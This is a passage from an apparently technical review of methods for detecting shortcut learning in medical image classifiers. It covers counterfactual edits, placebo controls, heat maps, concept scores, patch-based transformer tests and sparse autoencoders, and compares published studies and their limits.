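The edits changed the scores more when the training data had linked the device more strongly to the disease. The mean absolute change also increased with the strength of the link for rulers next to skin lesions, and for smiles when models estimated age from faces. This is good evidence that the method can rank models by how much they rely on a known cue.

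The mean absolute change for a single model is harder to interpret. Pacemakers did not help predict the label in the balanced data, yet editing them still produced a mean absolute change of 0.12 in the model trained on it, close to the 0.15 for the model with a moderate shortcut. Most of that 0.12 probably comes from incidental effects of the edit. The signed changes separate the two models much better. When the pacemaker was removed, the signed change was 0.14 for the model with the shortcut and −0.01 for the model trained on balanced data.

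An evaluator who only removed drains might have cleared the most biased model, which shows why it is worth editing in both directions. Removing drains lowered that model's scores by only 0.04, but its AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.65 on balanced data, so it clearly depended on something connected with drains. The edits may have left traces of the drains, or the model may have responded to other signs of treatment.

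The probe has two practical advantages over stratified evaluation. It doesn't require diagnoses for the test images, because it compares the model's outputs before and after the edit. It can also separate cues that occur together. If most patients with pacemakers also have a text marker on their X-ray, removing only the pacemaker can show which of the two the model uses, while a gap between strata can't. However, the method needs labelled examples of the device, so someone must already suspect that the model uses it.

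### Adding a disease to an X-ray

Newer editors accept text instructions. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, combined two existing image generators into a tool that adds a finding, such as fluid around the lungs, to a chest X-ray in response to a prompt. They were looking for models that use signs of one condition as evidence for another, a shortcut that doesn't involve devices or tags. A model may do this because many chest X-ray models check for a dozen or more conditions at once, and very sick patients often have several.

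The researchers first had two radiology readers, who did not know the prompts, check 400 edited images each. The readers judged about 93% of the 800 images to be realistic. For six of the eight conditions, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of cases. The researchers dropped the other two conditions, emphysema and lung nodules, because the finding was present in 76% and 70% of cases.

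They then added each of the six remaining findings to X-rays with no disease and ran four existing models on the edited images. In all four, adding one finding also changed the scores for conditions they had not added. The effects were smallest in a model called Ark+, where adding a lung mass still moved images up the ranking for every other condition by 20 to 58 percentile points.

Some of these responses may be correct. The readers found an enlarged heart that the prompt hadn't requested in 35% to 50% of edits for most conditions and in 92% of edits for fluid in the lungs, and a model that reported an enlarged heart in those images would be right. Hernia scores also rose when the tool added fluid to the lungs, but the same explanation is much less plausible there, since the readers rarely saw unrequested findings that were medically unrelated to the requested one.

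The choice of measure also makes the effects look large. Cooke and colleagues reported changes in percentile, meaning an image's rank among scores for that condition. Most scores for a rare condition are close to zero, so an image whose hernia score rises from 0.001 to 0.004 may pass many others and still be far below the decision threshold. Flip rates would show how many diagnoses the edits change.

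The researchers also trained a model on a mixture of real and edited X-rays. Its AUC on held-out NIH images was 0.04 to 0.14 higher than that of a comparable model trained only on real X-rays, and it responded much less to added findings irrelevant to the condition in question. But the edited images introduced a new shortcut. Because every edit had added exactly one finding, the model tended to underestimate the probability of a condition when another was present.

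### Letting a generator find the cue

All these edits test cues the evaluator already suspects. To search for unsuspected cues, the evaluator can have a generator make the smallest realistic change that alters the model's output, then ask experts what changed.

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues applied this idea to five systems that distinguish melanomas from harmless look-alikes. Two were public smartphone apps (Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection), two came from academic research (DeepDerm and ModelDerm), and one imitated the winner of a 2020 competition. The final version appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

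Their generator *G* takes an image *x* and a target score *c* and produces an edited image. Training pushes it towards three properties:

- *G*(*x*, *c*) looks like a real photograph, in that a second network can't distinguish it from one.
- *f*(*G*(*x*, *c*)) ≈ *c*, so the system under test gives the edited image the target score.
- *G*(*G*(*x*, *c*), *f*(*x*)) ≈ *x*, so asking for the original score again restores the original image.

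The third property discourages unnecessary changes because the generator has to be able to undo them. How strictly to enforce it is a matter of judgement. The researchers relaxed it until a person could see the differences, so "smallest" means the smallest visible change.

The researchers trained ten generators, one for each system on each of two datasets. One dataset contained ordinary photographs of skin, and the other contained dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument. Each generator took between a week and a month to train. For every original image, the generator made one version that the system scored as more benign and one that it scored as more malignant. The experts compared these two versions with each other instead of with the original. If the generator slightly blurs everything, the blur is in both versions and doesn't appear as a difference.

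Two dermatologists removed images with obvious artefacts. The researchers kept only originals whose edited versions passed for all five systems, which left 92 photographs and 100 dermoscopic images, or 960 pairs across the five systems. The dermatologists then worked independently, without knowing which system a pair came from or which version it classified as malignant. For each pair, they chose the image more likely to show a melanoma and listed every difference they noticed. They first described the differences in their own words, and the researchers later turned these descriptions into a menu. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so reading all 960 would take one person around 24 hours.

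Many of the findings were reassuring. Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every system, and in nearly every case it raised the melanoma score, as a dermatologist would expect. The exception was ModelDerm, where darker pigment lowered the score on dermoscopic images, a type of image it had never been trained on.

The systems also responded to differences unrelated to the lesion, including hair, brown spots, the texture of the surrounding skin, and how pink the whole image was. Darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference in the ordinary photographs and consistently went with a higher melanoma score. This difference was most prominent in the competition-style system, whose training images showed only light skin.

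DeGrave and colleagues confirmed one of these cues with a separate experiment. Software can shift an image's colour precisely without a generator, so they made all 20,260 dermoscopic images pinker, greener or bluer and ran the systems again. The results matched what the dermatologists had described. DeepDerm gave pinker images lower melanoma scores, while Scanoma gave them higher ones. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17, for DeepDerm. Lighting and camera settings can produce the same kind of colour shift, so this is a clear example of a previously unlisted shortcut based on acquisition conditions.

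They could not confirm the other cues this way because no reliable tool could add or remove features such as skin grooves without altering anything else. The explanations for those cues are also uncertain. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), study co-author Roxana Daneshjou suggests that a training set may have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That would explain the cases where hair raised the score, but in dermoscopic images hair usually lowered it.

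How often the dermatologists noticed a cue is a poor guide to how strongly a system relies on it. They reported a difference in pinkness most often for the competition-style system (42% of pairs in one direction), but DeepDerm responded most strongly to the colour shifts. Dermatologists may miss a subtle change that has a large effect on the score, and they will rarely report a cue that is present in few images.

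### One attribute at a time

When a generator changes several things together, an expert can't tell how much each one affected the classifier's output. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) uses a generator called StylEx that separates these changes. It represents each image as a long list of numbers, and changing one number tends to change one visible attribute, such as the width of a blood vessel. StylEx is also trained to preserve the classifier's output when it reconstructs an image, which encourages it to represent the details that the classifier uses.

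For each image, the method then automatically raises and lowers each number by a fixed amount and records the effect on the classifier's score. It keeps the attributes that change the score by more than 0.15 in the largest share of images, and discards any that raise the score in some images and lower it in others. A panel of machine-learning engineers, social scientists and medical specialists then looks at animations of each attribute and discusses what it is and why it might predict the label.

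Lang and colleagues applied this to eight tasks with eye photographs, retinal images and chest X-rays. Some of the attributes they found are below.

| Task | Change in the image | Effect on the score | The panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract | More spokes in the lens | Up | A known sign of cataract |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner | Up | Confounding by sex and age |
| High blood sugar | Wider pale ring around the cornea | Down | The sickest older patients had left the screening programme |
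| Abnormal chest X-ray | Different exposure | Up | Portable machines, which staff use for sicker patients |
| Patient is Black | Higher collarbones | Down | The mix of patients X-rayed with portable machines |

The cataract result shows that the search can recover a sign doctors already know, which is a useful check on the method. Evaluators hope for discoveries like the eyeliner result, because no hospital database would record eyeliner. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner.

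The evidence for these interpretations is weaker than in the dermatology study. The researchers compared the attributes with the medical literature and with the classifier's other outputs. For example, thicker eyeliner also raised the predicted probability that the patient was female. This fits the panel's explanation but doesn't test it. Researchers could do that by photographing the same people with and without eyeliner, much as the ink experiment did for skin lesions. The direction of the exposure result needs checking first, because the results section links abnormality to over-exposed, darker images, while the abstract links it to under-exposure.

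The collarbone result shows how easily a panel can explain a finding after the fact. Collarbones appear higher on portable X-rays, and because Black patients have higher hospitalisation rates, the panel expected higher collarbones to raise the score for Black race. When higher collarbones lowered the score instead, the panel suggested that the cause might be the training data, in which White patients made up a larger share of the portable X-rays than of the others. This may well be right, but the panel could have used portable X-rays to explain either result. Lang and colleagues present all their interpretations as hypotheses and call for further investigation.

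They also found attributes that clearly affected the score but that no expert could describe.

### What else an edit can change

A counterfactual probe relies on the edit changing only the intended property, without changing the correct answer. This assumption can fail in several ways, each of which needs a different control.

Generators also learn from data, so they can pick up the same spurious correlations as the model under test. If every X-ray with a tag also shows disease, a generator asked to add a tag may add signs of disease as well. Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by training their device classifier only on diseased patients, some with the device and some without, so that the device's presence did not predict disease. This isn't possible if the tag and the disease always occur together, because there are no diseased patients without the tag. In that case, the evaluator has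 to paste the tag in by hand or train the generator on images from elsewhere.

The generator in a search can also alter features that the classifier doesn't use. To demonstrate this, DeGrave and colleagues trained a classifier on images without red dots, so it had no reason to use them, and then trained generators on images in which every melanoma had one. The original version of their method altered the dot when it changed the classifier's output, which would have led an evaluator to report a shortcut that did not exist. In that version, the second network checked whether an edited image resembled real images with the target score, which rewarded the generator for adding anything those images had in common. In the revised version, the second network checked only whether the edited image resembled any real image, and the generator did not alter the dot. Planting a cue that the model can't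 be using is a good way to test any generator-based search before trusting it.

**Artefacts.** Editing leaves marks, and a model may respond to those instead of the cue. The control is a placebo edit, which uses the same tool on the same part of the image without changing the cue. Suppose pasting a tag raises the average score by 0.30, and pasting a blank square of the same size raises it by 0.25. The tag itself then accounts for only about 0.05:

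effect of the cue = (mean change after the edit) − (mean change after the placebo)

When a generator makes the edit, the evaluator can run the image through the generator with no change requested, as a placebo. Gurram's study of erased lesions used a similar placebo, an edited patch elsewhere in the image.

Adversarial changes are the worst artefacts in a search. Networks are often sensitive to faint patterns that look like random noise, and a generator rewarded for changing the output may find one. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) distinguishes these false counterfactuals from true ones, which stay close to real images and change something a person can recognise. It also recommends that each edit ideally change a single concept.

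Asking experts whether edited images look real helps, but the answer can depend on the type of image. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging*, specialists couldn't distinguish edited colour photographs of the retina from real ones, but they did better than chance with edited OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section. Even when experts approve the edits, a placebo is still needed because a network may detect traces that no specialist can see.

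An edit can change the correct answer. If removing a pacemaker also shrinks the heart, a lower score for an enlarged heart is correct. *TACE* (2024) makes a similar criticism of StylEx, which often changes the shape of the organ itself. Evaluators can control for this by having specialists diagnose the original and edited images without knowing which is which, then discarding pairs where the diagnosis changes. The readers in the *RoentMod* study did something close to this, and their work revealed how often the tool enlarged the heart.

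In a search, the correct answer often should change, because a generator used to make an image more malignant may draw a more malignant lesion. The dermatologists were first asked which image was more likely to show a melanoma. If they agree with the system, the edit has probably changed real signs of disease, though it may have changed other things too.

A search can miss cues that the generator can't reproduce. The first network design that DeGrave and colleagues tried failed to reproduce hairs, so a search with it would never have revealed that the systems responded to hair. StylEx works best on standardised images such as X-rays, and Lang and colleagues warn that it can struggle with photographs whose background, distance and lighting vary. Even if the generator reproduces a cue made of very fine pixel patterns, the experts won't see it. A search that finds nothing suspicious is therefore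 weak evidence that a model has no shortcut.

A second generator helps with both false alarms and omissions. DeGrave and colleagues retrained some of their generators from scratch and found that the same attributes changed. This rules out accidents of a single training run, but generators of the same design will share blind spots, so one of a different type is a stronger check. The model that Cooke and colleagues trained on edited X-rays did well on the counterfactual probe, but the same tool had made its training and test images, so the model may have learned to discount that tool's edits in particular. Its better results on real X-rays from other hospitals, for five of the six conditions, are more convincing.

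An audit can also edit images without a generator. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) builds its edits directly from the parts of the image that cause the classifier's decision. It argues that, for an audit, staying close to the original image and changing the decision matter more than achieving the most realistic result. Working without a generator avoids the generator's biases, but it makes the placebo and expert checks more important, because a less realistic edit is more likely to disturb the model in irrelevant ways.

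### From the model to the patient

Because the evaluator controls the edit, a well-controlled probe supports a causal claim about the model. For example, it can show that making an image pinker lowers DeepDerm's score. It does not show that the edited feature affects patients' health. Thicker eyeliner raises a classifier's score for low haemoglobin but does not affect haemoglobin levels.

Lang and colleagues found that making eyelid margins paler raised a classifier's score for high blood sugar. Their panel suggested a gland disorder that is more common in people with diabetes, but also listed medication, hygiene and make-up as possible causes. The edited images can't show which explanation is right, because they contain only what the generator and the classifier learned from the same photographs. Finding out would take a study of patients.

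Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, edited images of stained tumour tissue until a classifier changed its prediction, for example about microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of bowel cancer. They treated the edited images as explanations of the classifier and assessed the biology separately. To check the edits, they used independent classifiers, asked pathologists to describe the changes, and tested whether experts could tell synthetic images from real ones. They also divided each edit into a change in staining, which depends on the laboratory, and a change in tissue structure. For microsatellite instability, structure accounted for most of the shift in the predictions. This makes a staining shortcut less likely, although tissue structure can also vary with how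 a laboratory cuts and preserves its samples. Their classifiers use features from the generator's own encoder, so the results may not apply to a model built in another way.

A probe also doesn't measure how much harm a shortcut does. The dermatology systems gave higher melanoma scores to images with darker surrounding skin, which suggests that people with dark skin might get more false alarms. But the generators could not separate skin tone from lighting, and real patients with dark skin differ from the edited images in other ways. Measuring the false-alarm rate for these patients requires a stratified evaluation on real photographs of them. The harm also depends on how often the cue appears at a given hospital. A model that changes its diagnosis whenever it detects a tag will do no damage at a hospital that never uses tags, provided it can diagnose untagged patients from their lungs.

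*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) edits images without using a classifier. Its method compares a set of healthy images with a set of diseased ones, separates what the two sets share from what is specific to each, and swaps only the specific part. The paper presents leaving out the classifier as an advantage, because a classifier's own shortcuts can't distort the result. But the edits alone don't show an evaluator which cues a model relies on. If one hospital supplied all the diseased images, the swap could add that hospital's tag whether or not any model relies on it. The evaluator would have a list of suspected cues and would still have to edit each one and run the model.

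## Using explanations and internal features to search for shortcuts

An evaluator who doesn't know which cue to edit can use an explanation method to look for candidates. These methods calculate what influenced a trained model's output. They can work even when the model makes no mistakes, so in principle they could reveal a hospital tag that matches the disease perfectly, which slice discovery cannot do.

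### Three kinds of explanation

A heat map scores each pixel by its influence on the model's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, |∂*f*/∂*x*|, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly lighter or darker. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and Guided Backprop discards negative signals as it works backwards through the network. For the tag-reading model, a good heat map would highlight the tag.

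A concept score measures how much a model's prediction of a class depends on a concept that a person has named. In the best-known method, TCAV, the evaluator collects images that contain the concept and trains a linear probe to separate their representations from those of other images. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which moving the representation slightly along the probe's weights would raise the model's score for that class. To test for a tag, the evaluator must first think of tags and collect tagged images.

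The third kind ranks training examples by their influence on one test image. It estimates how the model's loss on that image would change if training had given a particular example more weight:

*I* = −∇ℓ(test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(train)

where ℓ is the loss on a single image and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If the test image has a tag, most of the top-ranked examples for the tag-reading model should have one too.

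Each heat map covers only one image, and a person can't carefully review thousands of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, therefore grouped similar heat maps automatically. A person needs to look at only a few maps from each group, and a group that highlights an odd place suggests a shortcut. The method exposed a classifier that recognised horses partly by a photographer's tag on the pictures, a cue that nobody had planted or told the algorithm about. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, note that the method needs no prior knowledge of the cue but offers no statistical test of a model's reliance on it. The method is also better suited to cues that stay in one place. If staff put a metal token in a different spot on every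 X-ray film, the maps may not look alike enough to form a group.

### Planting a tag, a stripe and a blur

The horse example is one success, so it doesn't show how often explanations reveal a cue that nobody suspects. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with planted shortcuts. They imagined an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

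They used X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees (to grade arthritis) and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they added a cue to the training images of one class. The cue was a text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model had learned the cue, they calculated

*P*(output is the cue's class after adding the cue | output was another class before)

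This is a flip rate, computed only on images that the model did not already assign to the cue's class. They called a model spurious if the rate was above 85%, and normal if it was below 10% for all three cues and every class. They excluded the models in between. The model from earlier sections that reads the lungs and uses the tag only in unclear cases would be excluded, since it would score just over 20%. The experiment therefore covers only extreme reliance, which is probably the easiest kind to detect.

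The researchers then compared explanations in three ways:

- The known-cue measure compares a spurious model's explanation of an image that has the cue with an ideal explanation that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares spurious and normal models on images without the cue. This represents an evaluator who doesn't know the cue and has no examples of it. If the explanations look the same, nothing warns the evaluator, so a high value is bad.
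- The false-alarm measure compares normal and spurious models on images with the cue. A high value is bad here too, because the explanation makes a sound model look like a faulty one. A variant compares the normal model's explanation with the ideal one.

They compared heat maps using SSIM, a standard index of how alike two images look, and treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The results for hand X-rays are below.

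| Cue and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, false alarm (against the ideal map) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known cue | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
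| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

When an image contained the tag, the heat maps of spurious models highlighted it fairly well. They failed to highlight the blur, even though the researchers knew where to look. An evaluator might also miss a blurred background by eye.

The false alarms are just as serious, because heat maps often highlighted the tag even for normal models, which ignored it. On the dog photographs, the maps of normal models resembled the ideal "tag only" map about as closely (similarity of 0.73 to 0.81) as those of spurious models did (0.71 to 0.88). An evaluator who saw the tag highlighted could hardly have told whether the model was normal or spurious. The counterfactual probe from the previous section solves this problem, and Adebayo and colleagues had used it to sort their models.

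The evidence on unknown cues is weaker than their conclusion suggests. They report that the heat maps give no sign of an unknown tag or stripe. But by their own scale, three of the four methods gave only weakly similar maps (0.35 to 0.39) for spurious and normal models on images without the tag. Only Guided Backprop gave nearly the same maps. This difference doesn't prove that an evaluator would notice a problem, though, because two normal models might differ just as much. An evaluator with only one model would also have no normal model to compare it with.

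### Concepts and training examples

Concept scores did better when the researchers knew the cue. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripe but not on the blur, and it raised no false alarms. When the tag was not among the concepts, the scores did not reveal reliance on it. For the hand X-rays, the other concepts were six anatomical regions that radiologists inspect, such as the wrist and particular finger joints. Spurious and normal models' scores on these concepts did not differ significantly in a statistical test. With so few concepts, the test could have missed a modest difference, but an evaluator would have had the same difficulty detecting one.

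A method called ACE is designed to remove the need for a list by cutting images into segments and treating groups of similar segments as concepts. The researchers tested whether the first step, segmentation, would isolate their cues. It isolated the tag in only 25% of cases and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

With training-example rankings, the choice of test image mattered most. For a tagged test image, a spurious model's most influential examples included more tagged images than a normal model's did. But someone who didn't suspect the tag would have no reason to choose a tagged image or to count tags in the results. A common quality check, which measures how many of the top-ranked examples belong to the same class as the test image, was misleading because it gave better results for spurious models. This makes sense because all the tagged training images belonged to one class.

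### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether explanations helped people. They recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and showed them dog-breed classifiers with SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV scores, influential training examples or no explanation. They told only some participants about possible spurious cues. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

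| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Spurious model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that no method was effective for participants who did not know about the cues, because none led them to reject the spurious models. Among participants who knew about the cues, only the TCAV group gave a spurious model a median rating below the midpoint.

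The ratings are a little more favourable to explanations than that. Uninformed participants gave spurious models a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three types, and the paper marks these differences as statistically significant. The training-example group also gave normal models a 3, so its lower rating seems to reflect general caution. But the SmoothGrad and TCAV groups gave normal models a 4, so those explanations may have made people somewhat more doubtful of the right models. A shift from "probably" to "unsure" would not stop a hospital from buying a faulty product, though it might prompt someone to run another test. The participants were not specialists examining images from their own field, and 52 of them had no familiarity with machine learning.

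### What the reply disputes

Later the same year, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) criticised these measures in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. In one example, they used artificial heat maps for models that classify simple shapes. An ideal map, which highlighted a planted stripe whenever a model relied on it, scored 1.000 on the known-cue measure, while a map of random noise scored 0.965. A similarity score can therefore be high even when the explanation contains nothing useful. Scores for heat maps, concepts and training examples also aren't comparable, because each uses a different scale.

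The alternative replaces the human reader with a classifier:

1. Train 100 models with a planted cue and 100 without it.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each type, and train a classifier to tell from an explanation which type of model produced it.
3. Test the classifier on explanations of new images from the remaining 60 models.

The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy, and 50% means that it could only guess. The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier were perfect, its loss would be

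loss = 1 − *D*(explanations from normal models, explanations from spurious models)

where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits if the two sets of explanations have identical distributions and 1 bit if they don't overlap at all. Real classifiers were not good enough for this to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead. On this measure, the random maps scored 51% and the ideal ones 82%.

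They then tested real explanation methods on two datasets of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the planted cue.

| Dataset and cue | Heat maps | Training examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
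| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

All the scores are above chance. On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even with heat maps of images that lacked the cue and belonged to classes unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would reveal to a person that the model was faulty.

The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest, and both can be right. Adebayo and colleagues found that people mostly wouldn't detect an unknown cue from an explanation. Cardozo and colleagues found that the explanation does contain information about the model's reliance on the cue, but they also say that people often can't perceive this information.

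Their paper does not offer a way to find unknown cues, though. For each cue, the researchers trained the classifier on 140 models whose type they already knew, then tested it on models with the same cue. An evaluator with one hospital model has no such collection, and building one would require choosing a cue to plant. A more relevant experiment would train the classifier on models with one cue and test it on models with another. The near-perfect scores on unrelated images also raise the possibility that the classifier detected a general side effect of training on altered pictures, which a model that learned its shortcut from real data might not have.

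### Searching patches in vision transformers

Newer work uses vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares called patches and process each as a separate unit called a token. In *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025) look for patches that distinguish one group of images from another.

1. Average each image's patch representations and divide the images into two clusters.
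2. Take the 20 most typical images of each cluster.
3. Select the 200 patches from each cluster that differ most, on average, from the patches in the other cluster.
4. Have a vision-language model describe these patches, and a language model summarise the descriptions.
5. Let a person decide which cluster contains a shortcut, or apply an automatic rule.

The automatic rule picks the cluster with the highest value of

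*h* + *e*^(−*b*₁) + (1 − *e*^(−*b*₂))

where *h* is high if most of the cluster's images belong to one class. The other terms use Brier scores, which are the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the actual outcome. *b*₁ is the score for images of the cluster's main class and *b*₂ the score for the rest. A cluster with a shortcut should contain mostly one class, with confident correct predictions for that class and confident wrong ones for the exceptions.

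The rule always picks a cluster, even if the model has no shortcut. It also can't distinguish the tag-reading model from the lung-reading one. If each model's clusters follow its output, both models have a "diseased" cluster of 450 diseased and 50 healthy images, with confident errors on the 50, so the rule gives both clusters the same value. But one set of patches would show tags and the other lungs. The descriptions are therefore the most useful part of the method, and a person should read them. In a user study, participants used them to identify the shortcuts correctly.

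The algorithm received no labels for the cues, but the researchers knew what it should find. One of their datasets contained skin images in which coloured bandages are a known shortcut. According to the *Supplementary Material* (2025), they created test cases by cutting bandages out of unused training images and pasting them onto malignant tumours. Dividing the images into only two clusters also works best if one shortcut dominates the data. A hospital's X-rays might split by view or sex instead.

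Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, came closer to a search for something unknown. They remove one of an image's 196 patches at a time and record how much the model's confidence in the correct class falls. Because a transformer accepts any number of patches, they don't have to fill the gap with black or grey, which avoids some of the problems with masked images. They then compare the patches inside a box around the object with those outside it:

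score = (largest fall from removing a patch outside the box) / (largest fall from removing a patch inside it)

A score above 1 means that the most influential patch is outside the object. The researchers computed this score for three transformers on nearly 39,000 ImageNet photographs, without planting or naming any cue. In some of the high-scoring images, the model had relied on a watermark. The algorithm was therefore not given the cue, but someone had to supply the boxes around the objects, much as a masking test needs an outline of the lungs.

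After looking through several hundred images, the researchers attributed many high scores to other causes: inaccurate boxes, very small objects, other objects in the scene and classes that look alike. The supervised model's highest class average among correctly classified images was 4.99, for "space bar". The box covers only the space bar, so the rest of the keyboard counts as background.

The formula also tends to give small objects higher scores. When the box covers at most 40 patches, at least 156 lie outside it, and the largest of 156 values will tend to exceed the largest of 40 even if the model gives neither region more weight. For correctly classified images, the supervised model's score averaged 0.88 with the smallest boxes and 0.51 with the largest. A version of the score based on averages instead of maximums showed the opposite pattern (0.37 and 0.64). *Token-Based Detection of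 Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* interprets this difference as a sign that the maximum is better at detecting shortcuts for small objects, but the number of patches may explain much of it. The researchers have not checked their scores against known shortcuts.

Removing one patch at a time can also miss a cue. If a hospital tag covers two patches and the model can recognise it from either, removing only one does not change the output, so both patches get a score of zero.

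### Locating a suspected cue

Achara and colleagues use a method called OSCAR to locate where in an image a model finds an attribute, such as the patient's sex. The evaluator must already suspect the attribute and have labels for it. The method is useful for attributes that specialists can't see, such as sex in brain scans.

OSCAR compares three models. One is the model under test, another predicts the attribute, and the third is a reference model trained on data in which the attribute and the diagnosis are roughly unrelated. For each model, the method makes heat maps of the test images, divides them into regions, ranks the regions by importance in each image and takes the median rank. It then uses the reference model's ranks to predict those of the other two, and correlates what is left over:

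ρ = corr(*e*(test), *e*(attribute))

where each *e* is the part of a model's ranking that the reference model does not explain. A high value means that the tested model pays extra attention to the same regions as the attribute model. A map of each region's contribution to ρ shows where the overlap is.

The researchers built the shortcuts themselves. In 9,950 of 10,000 training X-rays, for example, the patient's sex determined whether the image showed fluid around the lungs. The correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92 for these X-rays, depending on the network and the regions, and 0.89 for brain scans. The correlation fell as they added more exceptions to the training data. A linear probe was much less informative. With one type of network, it predicted sex with an AUC of 0.924 from the biased model and 0.909 from the balanced one, though only the biased model had a strong shortcut.

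With such extreme data, the diagnostic model had learned almost the same task as the model that predicted sex, so their use of similar regions is unsurprising. The method also needs roughly aligned images and enough data to train a balanced reference model. An evaluator with sex labels could detect the shortcut more easily with a stratified evaluation, but OSCAR shows where the shortcut is in the image, which can help identify what the model is responding to.

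### Splitting the representation into features

Sparse autoencoders look for candidate cues inside the model without a list of concepts. An autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's representation **h** from a list of numbers **z**, which is usually much longer than **h**. A common version minimises

‖**h** − **Dz**‖² + λ‖**z**‖₁

where **D** converts the list back into a representation. The second term penalises large values, so most of the numbers are zero for any given image. Each number then tends to respond to one recurring property, called a feature. A person can look at the images that activate a feature most strongly and try to say what they have in common.

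If this worked perfectly on the tag-reading model, one feature would be active on every tagged image and no others. The evaluator could find it by setting each feature to zero in turn, measuring how the diagnosis changes, and then looking at images that activate the few features with the largest effects. The evaluator needs to measure the change because the model may not use every feature it encodes.

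There is little direct evidence that people can find unsuspected shortcuts in image classifiers by inspecting explanations or internal features. *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) proposes a lightweight method for reducing a model's reliance on shortcuts in settings such as medicine, where retraining a model or labelling more data is often impractical. The method is "weakly supervised", meaning that it still uses limited guidance from labels. A direct test would plant a cue in a model, give evaluators the model's features without telling them whether there is a cue, and count how often they find it. The test should also include models without a planted cue, because a person who looks through hundreds of features will probably find some that look suspicious in any model.

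## Pretrained image models whose later uses are unknown

Most of the methods so far test a model built for one task, such as detecting pneumonia. Many developers now start from a pretrained encoder, a network trained on a very large image collection, usually without diagnostic labels, to convert images into embeddings. Hospitals and companies then train small classifiers on the embeddings for tasks that the encoder's developers may never have considered. A large encoder of this kind is a foundation model.

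Nobody can list an encoder's confounds in advance, because they depend on the later task and its training data. For example, information about which scanner took an image helps a tumour classifier fit its training data only if scanner and diagnosis are correlated in those data.

In the two-number representation from the discussion of linear probes, the score was *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂, where *h*₁ measured disease and *h*₂ the hospital tag. The encoder determines *h*₁ and *h*₂, and a later user's training data determine the weights. An encoder is susceptible to the shortcut if a classifier trained on it would readily use *h*₂ when the data link the tag to the disease. The shortcut is realised when a particular classifier has a *w*₂ large enough to change its diagnoses. An evaluator can measure susceptibility before anyone has chosen a task, but can confirm a shortcut only in a specific use.

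Susceptibility also depends on how strongly the encoder represents the cue. Training methods commonly penalise large weights, which favours cues that differ a lot between images, because these cues need only a small weight.

### Tissue or hospital

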